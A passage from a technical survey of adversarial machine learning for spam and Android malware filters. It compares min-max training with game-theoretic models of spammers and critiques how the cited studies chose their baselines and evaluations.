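The version with smaller moves did poorly on artificial data whose classes lay close together. It gained less than one point over the ordinary support vector machine, and changing its setting made little difference. This is probably because the form used there forbids any move in a feature that has opposite signs in spam and in the legitimate average. Since the artificial data were centred near zero, this ruled out many of the moves that the test attack made.

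Zhou and colleagues tried several settings for their own classifier but don't report tuning the ordinary classifier's regularisation. We therefore can't tell from their figures how much of the benefit comes from modelling the spammer and how much from a better penalty. The attack also ignores the classifier's weights. A spammer who knew them could do more damage by shifting the features the same distance in a better direction.

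### Spammers who change a few words

A spammer may prefer to change only a few words of a message. In *Feature Cross-Substitution in Adversarial Classification* (2014), Li and Vorobeychik simulated such a spammer, who looks for a small change that gets a message through. The spammer can send only a few test messages and gives up if the disguise would require changing the message too much. They mainly used Enron emails, half of them spam, with 3,172 for training and 2,000 for testing. They also used 1,158 training messages from Ling-spam, which mixes spam with messages from a linguistics mailing list, and 476 training examples from a set of web advertisements.

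Li and Vorobeychik started with feature selection, the common practice of keeping only the most informative words. On the Enron data, both linear and non-linear classifiers needed more words to reach their lowest error under attack than without one. If a filter uses only a few words, a spammer can replace them with synonyms that the filter doesn't use. When Li and Vorobeychik made such substitutions easier for the simulated spammer, the error could rise further.

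One remedy is to group interchangeable words and treat each group as a single feature. On the Enron data, this simple method often beat two versions of Brückner and Scheffer's game-based classifier, but it did relatively poorly on Ling-spam.

Li and Vorobeychik's main method instead minimises the hinge loss after each spammer makes its best reply. The dual-norm formula doesn't apply because these spammers try to get through at the lowest cost rather than maximise the learner's loss. The problem needs integer variables, and Li and Vorobeychik had to group the spammers into 100 clusters to make it manageable. This method had the lowest error on all three data sets, though they present the results only as plots. As the simulated spammer was given more test messages, the method gave weight to more features, even though its L1 penalty favours using few.

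The test partly favours this method because it is trained against the same kind of spammer used in the test, while Brückner and Scheffer's classifiers are trained against a different kind. The main text also doesn't explain how Li and Vorobeychik set the regularisation of the ordinary support vector machine.

Li and Vorobeychik strengthened both comparisons in their 2018 study. They added a support vector machine that penalises the largest absolute weight. This is the dual norm for an adversary with a budget on the sum of changes, so it is the ordinary penalty that best matches the attack. Their own method still had a much lower error. One reason may be that the theorem linking this penalty to robustness assumes a single budget shared across all training examples, whereas each simulated spammer has its own. The theorem also does not account for the restriction that a word can only be present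 or absent.

The exact method handles only dozens of features, so the 2018 study also introduced a faster method based on retraining. The learner adds each successful disguise to the training data, keeps all the earlier ones, and refits until no new disguise appears. It usually finished in 5 to 20 rounds. It minimises a regularised loss, unlike the learner in Charles and colleagues' exponential lower bound. If the simulated spammer always finds its best disguise, the final training loss is at least as high as the loss under attack on the same examples.

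Retraining worked with thousands of features and was nearly as accurate as the exact method. It didn't seem to reduce accuracy on unmodified data by much, although adding disguised examples gives spam more influence on the fit. It also remained fairly robust when the test attacker behaved differently from the one in training, which is better evidence of robustness than a test with a matching attacker.

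### Android malware

An attacker who disguises malware has to keep the program working, a constraint that doesn't apply to altering images. In *Yes, Machine Learning Can Be More Secure!*, Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2017) tested a defence for Drebin, a malware detector that examines Android apps without running them. Each of Drebin's features records whether an app contains a particular item, such as a permission to send text messages or a call to a sensitive system function. A linear support vector machine adds up the weights of the items present and flags the app as malware if the score is zero or higher.

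The defence keeps every weight within fixed bounds. Since the features are 0 or 1, changing one of them shifts the score by at most the largest absolute weight. Suppose a malicious app has a score of 2 and the decision boundary is at 0. If the attacker can remove two features with weights of 1, two changes bring the score down to the boundary. If every weight must lie between -0.1 and 0.1, the attacker needs at least 20 changes.

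Bounding the weights helps only if the classifier uses more features, because shrinking all the weights together would also shrink the score. The hinge loss pushes the classifier to do this, since reaching a margin of 1 with weights of at most 0.1 and no intercept takes at least ten features. Dekel and colleagues capped the weights for the same reason, and Li and Vorobeychik's extra baseline penalised the same quantity. Against attackers who can change only a few features, the defence therefore resembles a well-chosen ordinary regulariser, and Demontis and colleagues could keep Drebin's fast linear form.

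Demontis and colleagues simulated attackers whose knowledge ranged from none to full knowledge of the weights. They report that bounding the weights made evasion harder than earlier methods did, including others designed for security, and only slightly lowered the detection rate when there was no attack. Comparing against other secure methods is a stronger test than comparing against an unprotected detector alone. They left out attacks that hide an app's code completely, for example by encrypting it, because a detector that never runs the app can't analyze the hidden code, whatever its weights are.

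Most of these attacks change a list of features, and some altered lists may not correspond to any working app. Tong, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Feature Conservation in Adversarial Classifier Evasion*, separate research on evasion into attacks on the objects themselves and attacks on models of their features. A simulated attack on a feature model can exaggerate the danger by allowing impossible changes. It can also understate the danger if a single edit to a real file alters many features and the model penalizes the attacker for each one separately.

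Demontis and colleagues also changed the apps themselves with DexGuard, a commercial tool that developers use to make their code harder to analyse. Bounded weights gave some protection against these changes too. The changes are realistic, but they aren't the worst an attacker could make, because DexGuard wasn't designed to evade Drebin.

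## Tests on email gathered over time, and attackers with aims of their own

Spam keeps changing after a filter goes into use, and spammers do not follow the rules researchers choose for simulated attacks. Some researchers have therefore trained filters on old mail and counted their errors on mail that arrived later. The later mail reflects what spammers actually did, mixed with every other change in what people send and receive.

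### One person's mail over fifteen months

Liu and Chawla tested their max-min game in 2010 on fifteen months of one person's email. They trained on the first three months and tested on the remaining twelve, using only 20 of about 166,000 features. Training at the game's solution lowered the support vector machine's average error over the test months from about 23% to 14%, and logistic regression's from about 25% to 17%.

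These are large gains, but the cause is uncertain. Spammers write to evade the filters of big mail providers, and none of them was attacking a 20-feature classifier trained on this mailbox. Ordinary mail changes too, for instance when the mailbox's owner joins a mailing list. In *A Comparison of Ensemble and Case-Base Maintenance Techniques for Handling Concept Drift*, Delany, Cunningham and Tsymbal (2006) found considerable drift in the same email collections and attributed it to changes in both spam and legitimate mail.

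The small number of features may also have hurt the ordinary classifiers. If a filter relies on 20 words and a few of them fall out of use, its error rises even if no one is trying to evade it. More features or a better-tuned penalty on the weights might have produced some of the same improvement.

Part of the gain may also come from where the boundary lies. The max-min learner trains on spam that the adversary has moved towards legitimate mail, which tends to push the boundary the same way. Such a filter catches more of the later spam but may block more messages that people want, and an average error rate doesn't separate the two kinds of mistake. In a test on four other sets of 1,000 emails, Delany and colleagues had five classifiers vote on each message. Raising the vote needed to block a message increased the total error from 6.7% to 10.6%, but many mail providers would prefer that setting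 because it cut the share of legitimate mail blocked from 9.1% to 1.5%.

All twelve test months came after the training period, so the results don't measure clean accuracy, and the filter was not updated during that year. Delany and colleagues, by contrast, regularly updated a filter that compares each message with stored examples. They added misclassified messages to the examples daily and chose the features again monthly. Their filter tracked the drift at least as well as groups of classifiers that they also updated regularly. For a provider who can retrain, the useful comparison would be between a robust filter and an ordinary one updated monthly.

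### The spammer's own aim

Another objection is that a spammer wants mail delivered at low cost and has no interest in the filter's loss as such. A spammer gains nothing when the filter blocks a message from someone's bank, but an adversary who maximises the filter's loss would want to cause that error. Brückner and Scheffer argue that min-max training therefore often makes overly pessimistic assumptions. In their example, a fraudster wants to profit from stolen account details and an email provider wants to catch spam with almost no false alarms, and these goals are not exact opposites.

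In their 2011 game the learner commits to the weights first, and a single player who stands for all senders, honest and dishonest, then replies. For each message x, this player chooses a new version x′ to minimise

s(w·x′) + κ‖x′ − x‖²,

where s is the sender's own loss and κ is the movement cost. The learner chooses w to minimise its ordinary loss on the changed messages plus the usual penalty on the weights. If s is the negative of the learner's loss, the game is zero-sum and the learner's problem is min-max training with a movement cost.

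Brückner and Scheffer try two other choices of s. Spam is the positive class, so the filter is more likely to block a message with a high score. The linear loss uses the score itself as s, while the logistic loss uses s = ln(1 + exp(score)), which flattens out when the score is very negative, meaning that the filter classifies the message as legitimate by a wide margin.

Under the linear loss, the sender's best reply is to add −w/(2κ) to every message. Under the logistic loss, it is to add −pw/(2κ), where p is the spam probability the filter assigns after the change. The table shows the scores of two messages after each kind of sender has replied, using the weights w = (1, 2) from the earlier worked example and κ = 0.5.

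| Sender's aim | Spam, score 2.5 before | Legitimate mail, score −2.5 before |
|---|---|---|
| Raise the learner's hinge loss (zero-sum) | −2.5 | 2.5 |
| Lower the score (linear loss) | −2.5 | −7.5 |
| Avoid being blocked (logistic loss) | 0 | −2.8 |

All three senders shift spam in the same direction, but by different amounts. They differ mainly in how they treat legitimate mail. The zero-sum adversary changes a harmless message so that the filter blocks it. The sender with a linear loss makes the message look even more harmless, and the sender with a logistic loss hardly changes it, because the filter would deliver it anyway.

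In the linear version, this reply lowers every score by the same amount, ‖w‖²/(2κ), so an unpenalised intercept would cancel it, as it cancels a shift shared by both classes in Liu and Chawla's game. Brückner and Scheffer use no intercept in their formulation, so any gain from the linear version may come largely from a better threshold. In the logistic version, the reply moves spam further than legitimate mail, and no change of threshold can undo that.

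### Solving a game with two different losses

Unlike min-max training of a linear classifier, this game is generally not a convex problem. It is a bilevel problem, meaning that one player's optimum is a constraint on the other's, and such problems can be NP-hard even when every function is linear. Brückner and Scheffer reduce this difficulty by making the sender's problem strictly convex, so that the sender has exactly one best reply to each w. That reply moves each message along w, so a single number per message describes it, and one equation determines that number. The learner then minimises over the weights and these numbers together.

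The combined problem is smooth but not convex, so standard solvers find a point that satisfies the necessary conditions for a minimum, and a different starting point may lead to a better one. The theorem also assumes that every point in the feature space corresponds to some possible message, which is false for email when each feature records only whether a word is present.

### Four collections in order of date

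Brückner and Scheffer tested the game on four email collections of between 75,000 and 170,000 messages. Three cover periods of almost three to seven years, and the fourth, TREC 2007, covers about three months. They trained on samples of 200 spam and 200 legitimate messages from the oldest 4,000 in each collection, and repeated this 20 times. They divided the later mail in each collection into 20 successive periods and compared the methods in each period, giving 80 comparisons for every pair of methods. They scored the methods by F-measure, which combines the share of spam caught with the share of blocked messages that were spam.

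One of the methods, min-max training of logistic regression, let the adversary move every message, spam or not, by a fixed Euclidean distance ε, so its worst-case loss is the logistic loss with ε‖w‖ subtracted from the margin. The table gives the number of periods in which each method was significantly better or worse than ordinary logistic regression, and the number in which it was significantly better or worse than this min-max version.

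| Method | Better–worse than ordinary | Better–worse than min-max |
|---|---|---|
| Min-max with a Euclidean budget | 29–0 | |
| Worst-case rescaling of features | 41–3 | 39–10 |
| Sender with linear loss | 48–6 | 46–17 |
| Sender with logistic loss | 57–5 | 48–9 |
| Separate aims, simultaneous moves | 72–0 | 57–2 |

Min-max training never did significantly worse than ordinary logistic regression on later mail. The models in which senders have aims of their own did better still. The order of play seems to have mattered less than the senders' aims, since the learner-first game with the logistic loss beat the simultaneous game in 16 periods and lost to it in 14.

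The second row makes the evidence against worst-case training less clear. That method is a support vector machine that also prepares for the most damaging permitted change, but the change is a rescaling of features. It was roughly level with the linear sender, winning 20 periods and losing 23. So a worst-case method with a more suitable set of changes came close to one of the two learner-first models. The Euclidean version also let the adversary disguise legitimate mail as spam, which hardly anyone does. Its poor results against the other models may be due more to that permitted set than to preparing for the worst case.

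The comparison with ordinary training is fairer than in many simulated tests, because Brückner and Scheffer tuned every method separately by cross-validation. However, they tuned on old mail, which could not show how strongly spammers would react later. Cross-validation selected the settings that helped on mail from a single period, which suggests that the games work partly as regularisers. This would also fit the results on the mail provider's collection, where the advantage was largest with few training messages and shrank as their number grew.

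Regularisation can't be the whole explanation, though, because most methods performed about equally well on the three-month collection, where the training samples were just as small. The game-based methods did better than the others on mail gathered over years, which had more time to change.

The logistic version of the model also predicts plausible behaviour. At the lowest movement cost reported, the simulated senders added about 15 words to each spam message and deleted about 18, but made only about three changes to each legitimate one. At sixteen times that cost, they changed about 16 words per spam message and left legitimate mail alone. This difference between the classes was not built into the model, but arises because honest senders already get their mail delivered.

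### An adversary who writes new messages

*Classification under strategic adversary manipulation using pessimistic bilevel optimisation* (Benfield, Coniglio and colleagues, 2024) starts from the problem of the unrealistic feature space. It keeps words as features, and its adversary generates new spam instead of changing existing messages. The adversary controls how often each word appears, and a smooth curve approximates the jump between absent and present so that the solver can compute gradients. The learner trains on the original data and the generated messages.

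An adversary may have several replies that serve it equally well. The game is called pessimistic because the learner assumes the adversary will choose whichever of these hurts the learner most. This assumption is less pessimistic than the one in min-max training, because the adversary pursues its own aims first and harms the learner only to break ties.

In the experiments, though, the adversary's aim is close to maximizing the learner's loss. It generates only spam (or fake reviews) and wants the classifier to label these messages legitimate. It can change them without limit or penalty. Its best response is a message that contains every word with a negative weight and no word with a positive weight, which is also what a zero-sum adversary would write.

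The algorithm does not appear to find this extreme reply. It searches for points that satisfy the necessary conditions for a solution. With q words, this means using second derivatives to solve 5q equations in 3q + 1 unknowns, or 5,000 equations for the 1,000 words in the experiments. The solver reached its tolerance in the reported runs, but the resulting classifiers depended heavily on where the adversary started. This may be partly because the curve for each word is steep, so small changes in a word's frequency leave most generated messages unchanged, and the adversary's gradient is close to zero even at a poor reply. Benfield and colleagues got the most consistent results by starting the adversary from word frequencies in real messages.

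The tests used 68,338 emails from 1993 to 2007 and about 3.2 million Amazon reviews of phones and accessories from 1998 to 2014. Classifiers were trained on the earliest 2,000 items of each set and tested on each later year. The score used, P4, is zero for a classifier that labels everything as spam, whereas the F-measure can be high for such a classifier if most of the mail is spam.

On email, the new classifiers were generally worse than ordinary logistic regression up to 2001 and better in later years. The generated spam did not resemble the spam of the early years, so training on it reduced accuracy until the mail changed. This is a trade-off between clean accuracy and robustness, measured on real data. Adding generated spam equal to 5% or 7.5% of the spam messages in the training set worked best, and 25% was the worst setting in every year but one.

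In every year from 2003, the new model did better on email than Brückner and Scheffer's model for at least one of the seven amounts tried. By the same measure, it did at least as well on reviews in every year from 2007. This way of counting favors the new model, since an operator has to pick one amount before seeing the later mail. The clearest result is on reviews from 2012 to 2014, where the new model did better with all seven amounts, though it did worse with all seven from 2004 to 2006. The tests did not include min-max training as a baseline.

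### A faster algorithm, tested across collections

Second derivatives are slow to compute when there are many features. *A Single-Loop Gradient Algorithm for Pessimistic Bilevel Optimization via Smooth Approximation* (Cao, Zeng and Zhang, September 2025) presents an algorithm that uses only first derivatives. It replaces the learner's objective with a smooth approximation, takes one gradient step for the adversary's side and one for the learner, and tightens the approximation as it goes. On an artificial problem with 100 variables, it took about one second to reach a given accuracy, compared with 4 and 87 seconds for two earlier gradient methods.

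Cao and colleagues prove that some of the iterates come arbitrarily close to meeting the first-order conditions for a minimum of the smoothed problem, but this doesn't guarantee the best weights overall. The proof assumes that the learner's loss is strongly concave in the adversary's data, whereas the hinge and logistic losses in their spam experiment are convex in the data. The theorem therefore doesn't cover the experiment, and the evidence for the algorithm on spam is purely empirical.

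For that experiment they trained on one of four email collections and tested on all four. The table gives the average accuracy for the logistic loss, in per cent. The middle column gives results from a general-purpose solver on a version of the game in which senders are penalized for every change. In the new version, senders are penalized only for changes along the 100 directions in which the mail varies most, on the assumption that these carry a message's real content.

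| Training collection | Ordinary logistic regression | Game, general solver | Game, new algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| TREC 2006 | 73.6 | 82.6 | 83.1 |
| TREC 2007 | 57.6 | 76.9 | 75.7 |
| Enron | 71.3 | 76.8 | 77.4 |
| Ling-spam | 52.8 | 72.9 | 72.9 |

Both versions of the game beat ordinary training by between 5.5 and 20.1 points, and the choice between them makes little difference. On mail from the training collection, the new version's accuracy ranged from 0.4 points below logistic regression's to 2.4 points above it, so the gain on other mail came without a visible loss of clean accuracy. With the hinge loss, there was one visible drop, from 97.7% to 93.7% on TREC 2007.

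The gains were large in large part because the ordinary classifiers did so badly. After training on TREC 2007, logistic regression classified only 17.3% of Ling-spam messages correctly. Spam makes up 16.6% of that collection, so the classifier was labelling nearly everything as spam. A filter that has never seen messages from a linguistics mailing list can fail on them even when no spammer is trying to evade it. Training on one collection and testing on another therefore measures how well a filter handles unfamiliar mail in general, and gives less information about evasion than training on older mail and testing on newer mail.

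The baselines were also weak. Cao and colleagues adjusted their algorithm's step sizes to each training collection but ran the ordinary classifiers with the default settings of the scikit-learn library, which make the support vector machine nonlinear. They did not compare the game with min-max training, which would have shown whether the spammer's separate aim caused any of the improvement.

### When both losses are squared errors

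One version of the game has much more convenient mathematics. Suppose the sender wants the score of a message to be z, and minimises (w·x′ − z)² + κ‖x′ − x‖². The best reply changes the score to

(w·x + az)/(1 + a), with a = ‖w‖²/κ.

This is a weighted average of the original score and the score z that the sender wants. It gets closer to z as the learner's weights grow or the penalty for changing the features shrinks. If the learner also uses a squared loss, a change of variables turns the game into a least-squares problem on the surface of a sphere. Earlier methods find the game's global optimum by solving convex programs, but they are slow when there are many features.

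Wei, Xu and colleagues present a faster algorithm for the spherical problem in *Low-Complexity Algorithm for Stackelberg Prediction Games with Global Optimality* (April 2026). It first factorises a matrix, which takes about n³/3 operations for n features if the data are dense, then repeats steps that each take on the order of n² operations. On very sparse artificial data with 15,000 examples and 30,000 features, it took 0.7 seconds, compared with 342 seconds for a convex program and 1.3 seconds for the best earlier iterative method. With 90,000 examples, the earlier iterative method was faster, taking 2.8 seconds compared with 9.0.

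On a sphere, points that satisfy the first-order conditions need not be globally optimal. Wei and colleagues prove that the algorithm approaches such points, and wrongly infer that they are globally optimal. In an example with one feature, a spam message is at x = 1, a legitimate one is at x = −1, the sender wants every score to be −1, and κ = 36. The learner's total squared error has a global minimum of about 0.002 near w = 1 and a local minimum of 1.9 near w = 33. If the algorithm starts close to the local minimum with its penalty parameter set to 50, it converges there. A user can detect this with a standard check on the curvature at the solution.

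In the reported tests, the algorithm reached the global optimum to within about 0.01% of the value from the convex program. The tests used artificial data and data on wine, buildings and insurance. They compared only solvers for the same game, so they are evidence about speed, not about whether the game makes better spam filters than min-max training does.

### What the designer has to know

Min-max training requires the designer to specify which changes the adversary can make, but not why the adversary would make them. The worst-case loss is an upper limit on the loss from any attacker who stays within the permitted set, including a careless or poorly informed one, and it also holds if there is no attacker. The limit applies to altered versions of the examples at hand, not to new kinds of mail, and it is of little use if the set is too small. If the set is too large, the filter may become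 useless, like the one that labelled every web page as spam in Zhou and colleagues' experiments.

A model of the sender's aims can improve accuracy when it is right, but a wrong model offers no such protection, even if the real sender is weaker than predicted. With the linear loss, w = (1, 2) and κ = 0.5, the learner incurs no training loss for a legitimate message with a score of 4, because the model predicts that its sender will lower the score to −1. Real senders of legitimate mail don't do this, so the score stays at 4 and the filter blocks the message. Brückner and Scheffer recommend their game over the worst case only when the sender can be assumed to act rationally to minimise a cost.

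Small errors in the estimated cost can matter too. Suppose all spam has a score of 3 and all legitimate mail a score of 0, and the designer calculates that lowering a score by more than 2 is not worthwhile for a spammer. A threshold of 0.9 then separates the classes perfectly, since disguised spam still scores at least 1. But if a reduction of 2.2 is worthwhile, all the spam gets through. *One-Shot Strategic Classification Under Unknown Costs* (2023) proves more generally that no guarantee of robustness is possible without further assumptions about the data and the error in the estimated cost. A min-max learner with a budget of 2 could fail in the same way, but a larger budget can guard against the error.

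The two approaches can also be combined. *Strategic Classification Made Practical* (2021) proposes that a learner who has only an estimate of the cost should minimise the loss under the worst cost in a set around that estimate. Ehrenberg, Ganz and Rosenfeld (2024), in *Adversaries With Incentives*, do the same for the attacker's goals by training against every goal in a plausible set. If the set contains all possible goals, the method becomes ordinary adversarial training. In their experiments, even mild knowledge of the attacker's incentives could help, though the gain depended on how those incentives related to the classification task.

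For spam, the most reliable such knowledge is that senders of legitimate mail don't try to get it blocked. A linear min-max classifier can use this without estimating costs, by subtracting ε‖w‖* from the margins of spam messages only. The problem stays convex, and the guarantee still holds for every spammer within the budget. None of the studies that tested bilevel games on email included this classifier as a baseline, so it is unknown how much of the games' advantage would remain against it.
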